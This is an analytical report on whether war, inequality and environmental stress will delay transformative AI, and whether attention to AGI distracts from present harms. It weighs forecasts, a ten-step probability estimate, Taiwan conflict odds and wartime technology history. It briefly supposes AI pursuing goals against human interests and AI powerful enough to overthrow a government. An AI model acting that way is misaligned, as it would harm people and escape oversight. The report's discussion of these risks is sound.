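# Can a divided world coordinate on transformative AI, and does attention to AGI distract from present problems?

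## The two arguments and the terms they use

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are working towards it, and people disagree about how much effort everyone else should put into preparing. Those who favour very little preparation make two arguments. The first, which this report calls the division argument, is that war, inequality and environmental stress will keep such a demanding technology from arriving soon. The second, usually called the distraction argument, is that talk of advanced AI takes effort away from addressing the damage that existing AI does now.

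The division argument is a forecast about a technology, and the distraction argument is a claim about human attention. People often confuse the two, and using the main terms in different senses adds to the confusion.

### Terms

"Transformative" describes the effect of AI, whatever kind of system produces it. If AI systems took over most scientific research and office work, and economic output began to grow several times as fast as it does today, those systems would be transformative AI even if each could do only one job.

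Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An example would be a single system that could replace a company's accountant, lawyer and programmers, learning each job much as a new employee does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 does not meet this standard because current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

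The exact definition of AGI is disputed. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) objected that this reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to economic ones. They offered no definition of their own because they took the disagreement over the word as a sign that people want different things from the technology.

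Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and pollution. In a mild but clear case from early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025).

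Future AI risk is the chance that AI more capable than today's will cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, warned of this risk in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current course, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

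Present and future risks from AI overlap. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could lead to extinction. In the first, AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, which usually presupposes AGI or something more advanced. In the second, people misuse AI, for instance to make weapons, or have accidents with it, which may not require AGI. In 2022, researchers showed that a system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A critic who rejects every forecast about AGI therefore still has some catastrophic risk to address.

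### The premises

The division argument, in short form, runs as follows.

1. Building transformative AI takes years of cooperation. Suppliers in several countries must keep delivering chips and machinery, investors must keep paying, and electricity and skilled staff must stay available.
2. War, inequality and environmental stress disrupt that cooperation, and they make one another worse, so that the total harm exceeds the sum of the parts. (The word for this is polycrisis.)
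3. The disruption will be severe enough to stop AI development or delay it for a long time. (This is derailment.)
4. Transformative AI will therefore not arrive soon, and effort spent preparing for it would do more good elsewhere.

Few people would deny the first two premises outright. The argument depends mainly on the third, which requires the disruption to be larger than the pressure to build. Rivalry between states may itself increase that pressure.

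Swoboda and colleagues constructed a formal version of the distraction argument from press articles and interviews by critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. A condensed version follows.

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate policy debate while arguing that the industry should regulate itself. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Politicians aim their bills at AI that does not exist yet.
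2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today.
3. So the discussion distracts from that harm.

For each effect in the first premise, we can ask both whether it happened and what caused it. Investment in AI did rise sharply as worry about extinction spread, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both.

The conclusion also supports moving effort away from future risk only if the loss to work on present harms outweighs whatever discussing AGI achieves against future ones. Economists would call this loss crowding out, meaning that one cause gains attention, money or staff at another's expense. It is much easier to show that some crowding out occurs than to show that the loss exceeds the benefit.

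"Attention to AGI" can also refer to different activities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal, which they think encourages vague concepts and bad science, while Gebru objects to warnings about AGI's dangers. One could agree that AGI is a poor research goal and still want people to study what happens if a company reaches it.

### Building and restraining

Whether division slows AI depends on which kind of coordination it damages. Coordination to build means cooperating on the supply chains, capital and skilled staff needed to produce the technology. Coordination to restrain means that those able to build the technology agree to limit, slow or supervise it.

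Building transformative AI requires few participants. In 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company needs suppliers, customers, electricity and a government that does not stop it, but it does not need the consent of its competitors or the United Nations.

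Restraint has the opposite structure, because one capable party that refuses can undo it. A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Let *n* parties be able to build transformative AI, and let each have a probability *b* of carrying on through whatever crises come. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one carries on is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*.

Now let each have a probability *k* of keeping an agreement to hold back. The chance that all of them keep it is

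*k*^*n*.

With five parties, somebody keeps building in 97% of cases even if *b* is only 50%, while the agreement holds in just 33% of cases even if *k* is a generous 80%. The inputs are invented, but over a wide range of values, a world too divided to keep a treaty can still produce the technology.

A defender of the division argument should challenge the independence assumption. AI companies share suppliers, and some stages of chip production are choke points, meaning they have so few firms that losing one would hurt every AI company at once. A single shock could therefore hurt them all when five separate misfortunes would not, so the Iran war's effect on chip supply is relevant to the question.

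The parties to an agreement also affect each other's choices. If one cheats, the others have a reason to cheat too, whereas good verification, meaning ways to check that everyone complies, gives them a reason not to. "Everyone able to build it" may also be a small group. If only companies in the United States and China are near the frontier, talks between those two governments could cover most of what matters, at least until others catch up. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that antagonising China is a mistake if a global treaty will be necessary, although they differ sharply on how soon AI will surpass people.

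### How the arguments bear on each other

If crises stop anyone from building transformative AI, future AI risk shrinks and present harms have a stronger claim on people's time, though existing models could still help someone make a weapon. But if development continues and crises only prevent an agreement to restrain it, those wars and rivalries increase future risk. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing may therefore be a reason to worry more about advanced AI rather than ignore it.

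Delay is an intermediate case. A depression that set AI back by ten years would postpone the risk without eliminating it, and the extra decade would help only people who used it to prepare.

None of this shows whether the distraction argument is true. Talk about transformative AI might win votes for rules on the systems people use today even if the technology is fifty years off, and it might push people refused loans by a biased algorithm off the legislative agenda even if the technology is due next year. Timing matters only for the extra premise about whether the loss is worth bearing. Diverting effort may be reasonable for a danger two years away even if it would be indefensible for one fifty years away.

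### AI in late 2026, and the spread of forecasts

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a typical model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Hundreds of other important results followed.

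AI also does a growing share of the work of developing AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

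The best outside evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its staff spent three months inside the company. According to Patel's summary, they concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

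Forecasters give very different dates based on this record. They are also forecasting different things, so the dates in the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow a government, on the current course | 1 in 3 within a year |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Company goal: March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
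| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI beyond the best humans, at least the better part of a decade away. AI's results in mathematics persuaded Patel that it could come sooner. AI is best at well-scoped problems with answers that a computer can check, and in Patel's view much of AI research consists of such problems, for example testing whether a new training recipe improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either.

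Fast forecasts then depend on a feedback loop in which better AI gets more out of a fixed stock of computing power, which produces still better AI, over many rounds. In Patel's debate, Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there was not enough evidence to be highly confident that the loop would run that far. Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than not that it would. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI itself expects possible bottlenecks in computing power and in tasks that resist automation, and has said that it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

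Sceptics can point to a gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs in jobs. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of this measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

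However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found nearly all too slow. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd expected faster progress than most and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; models reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI is transformative only if it changes the economy, and that change has barely begun to appear in economic statistics.

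Critics of attention to extinction often call the danger "long-term", as the AI executive Aidan Gomez did when criticising the AI Safety Summit's focus on it. Calling it that presupposes that the danger is far off, which is disputed. On Christiano's numbers, it could arrive before most bills now in draft become law. Even Erdil's estimate of 2040 is ten years before the date by which many governments have promised to reach net zero emissions, a goal few people think it is too early to work on.

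## The case that a divided and stressed world will not build transformative AI soon

Forecasts of AI progress mostly extend trends from years in which chips, money and electricity remained available. The economist Nouriel Roubini thinks the state of the world is a better guide. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, he contrasted the hopes people had placed in generative AI with a list of "megathreats": climate change, failed states, pandemics, cold and hot wars, and inequality that turns voters against liberal democracy. He saw a world "dominated far more by human stupidity than by AI", in which governments had mismanaged even the most obvious of these threats.

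Roubini questioned what AI would do for productivity and growth. The division argument requires the stronger claim that such threats will derail AI development, and that claim needs a mechanism. The most plausible mechanisms involve war, inequality, environmental stress and weak institutions.

### War and the supply of chips

The most exposed part of the AI industry is in Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, then made all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's.

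A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. Even a quick, bloodless takeover could therefore stop exports for years if other countries responded by halting trade. Exports could also stop if staff refused to work, saboteurs on either side wrecked the equipment, or China kept the chips for itself.

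Replacing the lost output would be slow. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plant in Arizona could take over some of the work, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected them to have no free capacity, and adapting a chip design to another factory's process takes a long time. New factories need machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. Each costs about $200 million and fills 40 freight containers, and by late 2022 ASML had built only about 150.

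War could also kill or conscript AI researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco or in London, and the threat of war alone could scare off investors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that progress in AI may itself make war more likely. If an American company came close to AGI, the leaders of Russia or China might expect to lose their export markets and military standing, and might decide to strike while they still could. Governments in that position might instead fund their own AI research, as they have funded other research in wartime, but that research would also need chips.

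### Inequality and backlash

Roubini argues that labour-saving technology has helped to widen inequality, and that the resulting anger has strengthened populist and autocratic movements. AI that replaces workers would, in his view, add to that anger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that as machines that can think and talk get rapidly cheaper, people will fear for their jobs, there may be unrest, and politicians will regulate. They estimate a 30% chance that regulation delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, the same as their estimate for war.

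Inequality also limits who can pay for AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count AGI as transformative only if it can work for less than $25 an hour. They say about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that. An employer who can hire a person for $2 an hour has no reason to rent a machine for $20 an hour. AI could then take over much of the work in rich countries while most of the world's workers carried on as before.

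Low wages, though, are a better reason to expect that transformative AI will be adopted slowly than that it won't be invented. A few rich companies and their customers can pay for the research, and concentrated wealth may make very large, risky investments easier to finance. Backlash is a more serious obstacle if it reaches the countries where the leading companies work.

### Competition for power, water and money

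AI needs a great deal of electricity while much of the economy is switching from fossil fuels to electricity. Only about a third of the world's primary energy goes into generating electricity, so replacing fossil fuels in transport, heating and industry would take the output of thousands of large power plants, even without AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how much AI itself would need. Their guesses for 2038 ranged from less than one gigawatt to more than 10,000, compared with the roughly 500 that the United States generates now. A nuclear plant takes about a decade to plan and build, so a country that discovers in 2035 that it needs hundreds of them will not have them by 2043.

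Hotter summers raise the demand for cooling just as droughts reduce the supply of water, which chip factories and many data centres use in large amounts. Governments also spend money on floods, fires and refugees that they might have spent on power grids or research. Budget cuts can do lasting damage to a technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that even the mild recession of 1969 may have set back travel to other planets by decades, because Congress cut the programmes that would have followed Apollo. But private investors pay for most AI development, so public budget cuts would probably slow it less than they slowed spaceflight.

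### Several crises at once

A rich country could probably cope with any one of these problems, but people who use the word "polycrisis" worry that they will come at the same time. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, a report from the Cascade Institute in Canada, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) explain how that could happen. Slow-moving stresses weaken a system's ability to recover from shocks, and then a sudden trigger tips it into crisis. In a forest, several seasons of drought are the stress and a lightning strike is the trigger.

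They identify 14 global stresses, including climate heating, economic inequality, volatile energy supply and the decay of political institutions. These stresses affect nine systems, such as food, energy, the economy and world order. Most stresses weaken several systems at once, so crises in different systems share a cause. In their example, COVID-19, the trigger was the virus's jump to humans, but the outbreak became a pandemic because people and animals were in closer contact, transport networks spread the virus quickly, and many hospitals were in poor condition.

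Lawrence and colleagues also describe weaknesses that any complex system can have. One is concentration, in which a network depends so heavily on a single hub that a shock there can disable the whole network. Taiwan's place in chipmaking fits this description.

Weak institutions make all of this worse because governments are supposed to contain crises. A competent government can ration electricity, keep ports open and rescue banks, but a government that faces a blockade, a debt crisis and a heatwave in the same year, while half the population distrusts whatever it says, may manage none of these. Such years are more likely than they sound. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a once-a-century disaster has about an 18% chance of happening in any 20-year period, and that with five kinds of once-a-century disaster, the chance of at least one over the same period is about 63%.

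The polycrisis account gives good reason to doubt that shocks will be small and separate, but it is much weaker evidence that AI development will stop. Lawrence and colleagues stress that triggers are largely unpredictable, so their model can support the claim that a crisis is likely sooner or later, but not that it will come before transformative AI. In their example, health systems returned to roughly their previous state, though under more strain, and the emergency set off a rush to develop vaccines. They also count the spread of AI as one of the 14 stresses, because its capabilities are outpacing its governance. This fits poorly with the idea that polycrisis will hold AI back.

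Roubini's main example, the failure to deal with climate change, has a similar problem. It is a failure to restrain the industries that cause climate change, and those industries kept producing throughout.

### A ten-step estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most explicit calculation of how much these dangers should lower our expectations. They wrote it for a forecasting contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and both thought AGI was likely eventually.

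"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" examines whether, by 2043, AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The paper divides this outcome into ten steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. It then does the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | Basis for the 2043 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 85% | Fast progress, but long struggles with walking, driving and radiology |
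| AI that learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Not needed | People take 20 to 30 years to train |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | Chips about 100,000 times less efficient than brains, with at most a 100-fold gain expected |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% | Basic tasks unsolved, but a good trend |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 99% | Average over seven scenarios for how much AI will need |
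| **All technical steps** | **1.06%** | **57%** | |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% | Fears about jobs and national security |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | Early AGI might advise people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% | 40% chance of severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI enough |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% | About 5% each for natural and engineered pandemics |
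| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% | 10% chance of a depression, 50% chance that it delays AGI enough |
| **All derailment steps** | **38%** | **72%** | |
| **Everything** | **0.4%** | **41%** | |

Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps, which divide the probability by 94, while the derailment steps divide it by 2.7. War, pandemic and depression, without regulation or delays caused by AI, divide it by just 1.7. Ruling out every derailment would raise the estimated probability of transformative AI by 2043 from 0.4% to only about 1%. The "less than 1%" claim is therefore mostly about software, costs and factories, and it gives little support to someone who thinks that a troubled world is the main obstacle.

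The derailment figures are also rough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are not experts on war and rely on other forecasters, whose predictions implied a 36% to 71% chance that China would attack Taiwan within about 15 years and a 20% to 45% chance of a global war. Their own intuitive estimates were lower, at roughly 30% and 10%. They settled on 40% for a severe war of either kind because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely. For depressions they had only one clear precedent, the 1930s, when American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s.

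### Is it fair to multiply?

Multiplying many probabilities together almost always gives a small number, even when each one is fairly high. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and discuss two ways such a calculation can mislead.

An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of several steps can leave out alternative routes. If a technology could come about in three different ways, showing that one will probably fail proves little. The estimate can also use the wrong probabilities, because the probability of each step should be calculated as if the earlier ones had succeeded. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the race into six stages and giving him even odds at each. But a candidate who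 has survived five stages is obviously strong, so his odds at the sixth are better than even.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI. They also adjusted for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. They point to the 41% estimate for 2100 as proof that their method can produce a high number.

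It can, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may not have adjusted the 2043 figures enough. If AI had already mastered the software steps, it could help design chips and robots, and investors who had seen it work would be far more willing to pay for power plants. Success at one step would raise the odds at nearly all the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this feedback and thought it would be slow, since steam engines helped mine the coal that powered steam engines, and computers helped design better computers, without any sudden leap in growth. Their numbers will seem much too low to someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, but not to someone who finds the historical comparison convincing.

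### What later progress has overtaken

Events since 2023 have settled part of that dispute, and the estimate for learning now looks the least accurate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI might have to learn most jobs as people do, through years of practice in which each attempt builds on the last. In that case, AGI invented in 2043 would not lead to AI chemists and lawyers until about 2073. They gave only a 40% chance that someone would find a faster way. Three years later, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and OpenAI has an automated research intern, and neither system spent decades in training. But both successes are in work with checkable answers, and learning a whole job may be harder.

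The cost estimate has also proved unreliable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and calculated that a human-level system on 2023 hardware might cost $1 million an hour to run. OpenAI routinely uses its research intern, which it could not do at anything like that price, so the brain was a poor guide for at least this kind of work.

The 60% for algorithms now looks low as well, although models still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests. We can infer little about robots from progress in mathematics. But robots matter only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set such a high bar, and AI could be transformative without them. They would not count an AI that matched people intellectually, advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers if it was expensive to run.

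Outside shocks matter more as the technical obstacles fall. Suppose, for illustration, that both software steps are certain, the cost step has an 80% chance, and robots are unnecessary. The chance that all the technical steps succeed is then 37%, and the derailment steps reduce it to 14%. That is a drop of 23 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original calculation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that their derailment odds depend on when AGI is expected. They assumed that if it arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last few years before the deadline, when even a short delay would make it miss. Faster progress makes shocks matter more but also leaves less time for them to happen. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially.

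### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan vary widely because they cover different events and periods. In November 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a consensus forecast of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. That same month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028 at 10% (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). On a separate question with far fewer forecasters, they put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035. A blockade could do much of an invasion's damage to AI, because TSMC's factories depend on steady deliveries.

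*Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites about 800 forecasters who put the risk of China invading Taiwan within ten years at 37%. McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby, thinks that is a little high and estimates 25%. Reasons to take these estimates seriously include China's new landing barges, its stockpiles of minerals that would help it withstand sanctions, and very low support for unification among Taiwanese people.

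The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 600 American foreign policy experts about risks in 2026, and they rated the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan at 50% or higher. A crisis can stop well short of war, so this does not contradict the much lower estimates for an invasion.

The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported on 1 October that US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, although Xi Jinping, China's leader, told his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. Anti-corruption purges have delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term in a row, the officials expect the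 risk of invasion to rise. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, reported that the party had made great gains in local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities, so the 2028 result remains uncertain.

Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that talk of a 2027 deadline has caused needless panic. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to what China has built, such as equipment for landing forces without a port and civilian ferries that can launch amphibious armoured vehicles. Being unprepared also does not rule out an attack. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) noted in March that China was in poor shape to fight when it went to war in Korea in 1950 and with India in 1962. In both cases China's leaders saw an immediate threat, and ICDS expects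 Xi to hold back in the coming years if Taiwan does not declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines.

On the whole, the 40% chance of severe war that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023 has held up better than their technical figures. But if the officials are right, most of the danger comes in 2028 or later. Much of that would be too late to stop transformative AI if Kokotajlo's forecast of 2029 is right, whereas if Erdil's forecast of 2040 is right, the world has to get through more than a decade of danger first.

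### Delayed or implausible?

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a war that sets AI back by five years, and otherwise no delay. The average delay is

0.30 × 5 years = 1.5 years.

That average matches neither possible outcome. If AI would otherwise have arrived in 2032, there is a 70% chance that it still does and a 30% chance that it arrives five years late, in 2037. A plan based on the average date of mid-2033 would be wrong in both cases.

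Whether a shock makes transformative AI implausible by a given date depends on how much time there is to spare. A five-year setback would make a technology due in 2041 miss a 2043 deadline, but not one due in 2032. This is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance that war derails AGI by 2043 but only 10% by 2100, even though the longer period leaves room for more wars. With decades to recover, only a war that permanently destroyed the ability or the wish to build AGI would prevent it by 2100.

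To argue that the state of the world makes transformative AI implausible, one therefore has to predict lasting ruin or repeated crises, each hitting before the industry has recovered from the last. Either could happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for instance, put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 at 10%. But the estimates for war, pandemic and depression are far too low to make either outcome likely. They support a real chance of a delay of several years.

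A delay caused by war is also a poor reason to stop preparing for transformative AI. McGuire and Ottinger expect an invasion of Taiwan to end much of the cooperation between Washington and Beijing, including on AI and pandemics. They estimate that losing this cooperation would by itself add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that AI or a biological disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They say they made up several of the inputs, and they left out the loss of Taiwan's chips, which could slow AI enough to outweigh the effects they counted. But if they are even roughly right, a war that delayed transformative AI would also make it harder to handle safely when it came.

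## The case that rivalry speeds the technology up

In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate, war can only lower the chance of AGI by 2043. An older line of thought holds that rivalry between states raises that chance, because states that fear each other pay for technology that peacetime customers would not buy and accept risks that peacetime regulators would not allow. If so, a divided world might get transformative AI sooner than a harmonious one.

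Fear of a rival can speed up a technology in several ways. Governments can pay for research, or promise to buy the product so that companies have a reason to risk their own money developing it. They can also relax or override rules, for instance by moving a project to the front of the queue for steel or electricity. A team afraid of coming second will try several approaches at once and accept that some of the money will be wasted.

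### The Manhattan Project

American scientists began pressing for faster atomic research in 1939 because they feared that Germany was building a bomb. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Nobody was sure which of two bomb fuels would be practical to produce, so the army built plants for both. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about what the money was for. The first test came in July 1945, three and a half years after President Roosevelt's tentative approval.

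The Congressional Research Service compared the atomic bomb project with the Apollo moon programme, which Congress funded after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Spending on the bomb and on Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Spending on energy research peaked at 0.1%, even though President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Most people regard the energy research as less successful than the other two programmes.

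This looks like good evidence that a rival matters, but the energy programme also had a harder job. The bomb project had one goal and one customer, while new energy technology had to be clean, reliable and cheap enough for private buyers. A crash programme to build AGI might also lack a single clear goal, since people cannot agree on what AGI is.

### Early computer chips

Every AI chip descends from the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. In the 1950s the American armed services each ran a programme to shrink electronics, and the army alone spent $26 million on its own. None of them produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments first demonstrated it in 1958, without government funding.

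The government's decisive contribution came later, as a customer. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using the new circuits in its main line of computers. NASA chose them for Apollo's guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, gives the sales that followed.

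| Year | Total US sales of integrated circuits | Share bought by the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% |

By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user, according to the Computer History Museum.

Mowery (2011) argues in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the prospect of large military contracts worked much like a prize and led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, one of the two main inventors of the integrated circuit, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending. Noyce had an interest in this estimate because his company sold the chips.

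Large orders also made chips cheaper. Mowery cites a finding that each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20% to 30%. If costs fall by a fraction *r* with each doubling, then after *d* doublings the cost is

(1 − *r*)^*d*

of what it was at the start. After ten doublings, a chip that had cost $100 to make would cost between $3 and $11. The government paid for the expensive early doublings, and private customers arrived once the price had fallen.

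Slomovic thinks the industry would probably have emerged without government support, because telephone networks needed better switches and computers were becoming too large and unreliable without integrated circuits. On this view, government support brought the industry forward by a few years at most. That is a modest gain compared with the one for the atomic bomb, which had no private customers.

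Military interest can also slow a technology down by making it secret. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, waited until a week before the public announcement to tell the armed forces because it feared they would classify it. Instead, they paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a conference on how transistors worked.

Britain's experience suggests that the technology could develop more slowly with less military demand. The British radar researcher G.W.A. Dummer described the idea of an integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But Britain was pulling back from missile and space programmes by the end of the 1950s, and a comparison Mowery cites found that British research contracts were smaller than American ones and further from anything a company could sell.

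### Did the wartime gains last?

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence that war can advance technology. It examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American civilian research for World War II. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work that included radar, penicillin and rockets. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

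Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's wartime patents that the office had funded. Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of money were growing no faster than those that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding, after allowing for pre-war differences. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back when it ended, and by 1965 was more than ten times its pre-war level.

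Officials may have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that the office chose projects for their likely use in the war and gave little thought to civilian demand afterwards.

A harder problem is that clusters can grow at one another's expense. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Boston to work on radar and stays, Boston gains patents that Ohio loses. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method measures how research became concentrated, not how much the whole country gained. They do find that American patenting rose relative to foreign patenting after the war in the technologies the office had funded, which suggests a national gain. But many of the foreign inventors worked in countries that the war had damaged far more.

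### Evidence that war slows progress

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the Second World War interrupted American progress. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculated that manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital fell by 1.4% a year over that period, leaving it about 9% lower. From 1941 to 1945 alone, it fell by 5.1% a year. It had risen by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, a period that includes the Great Depression.

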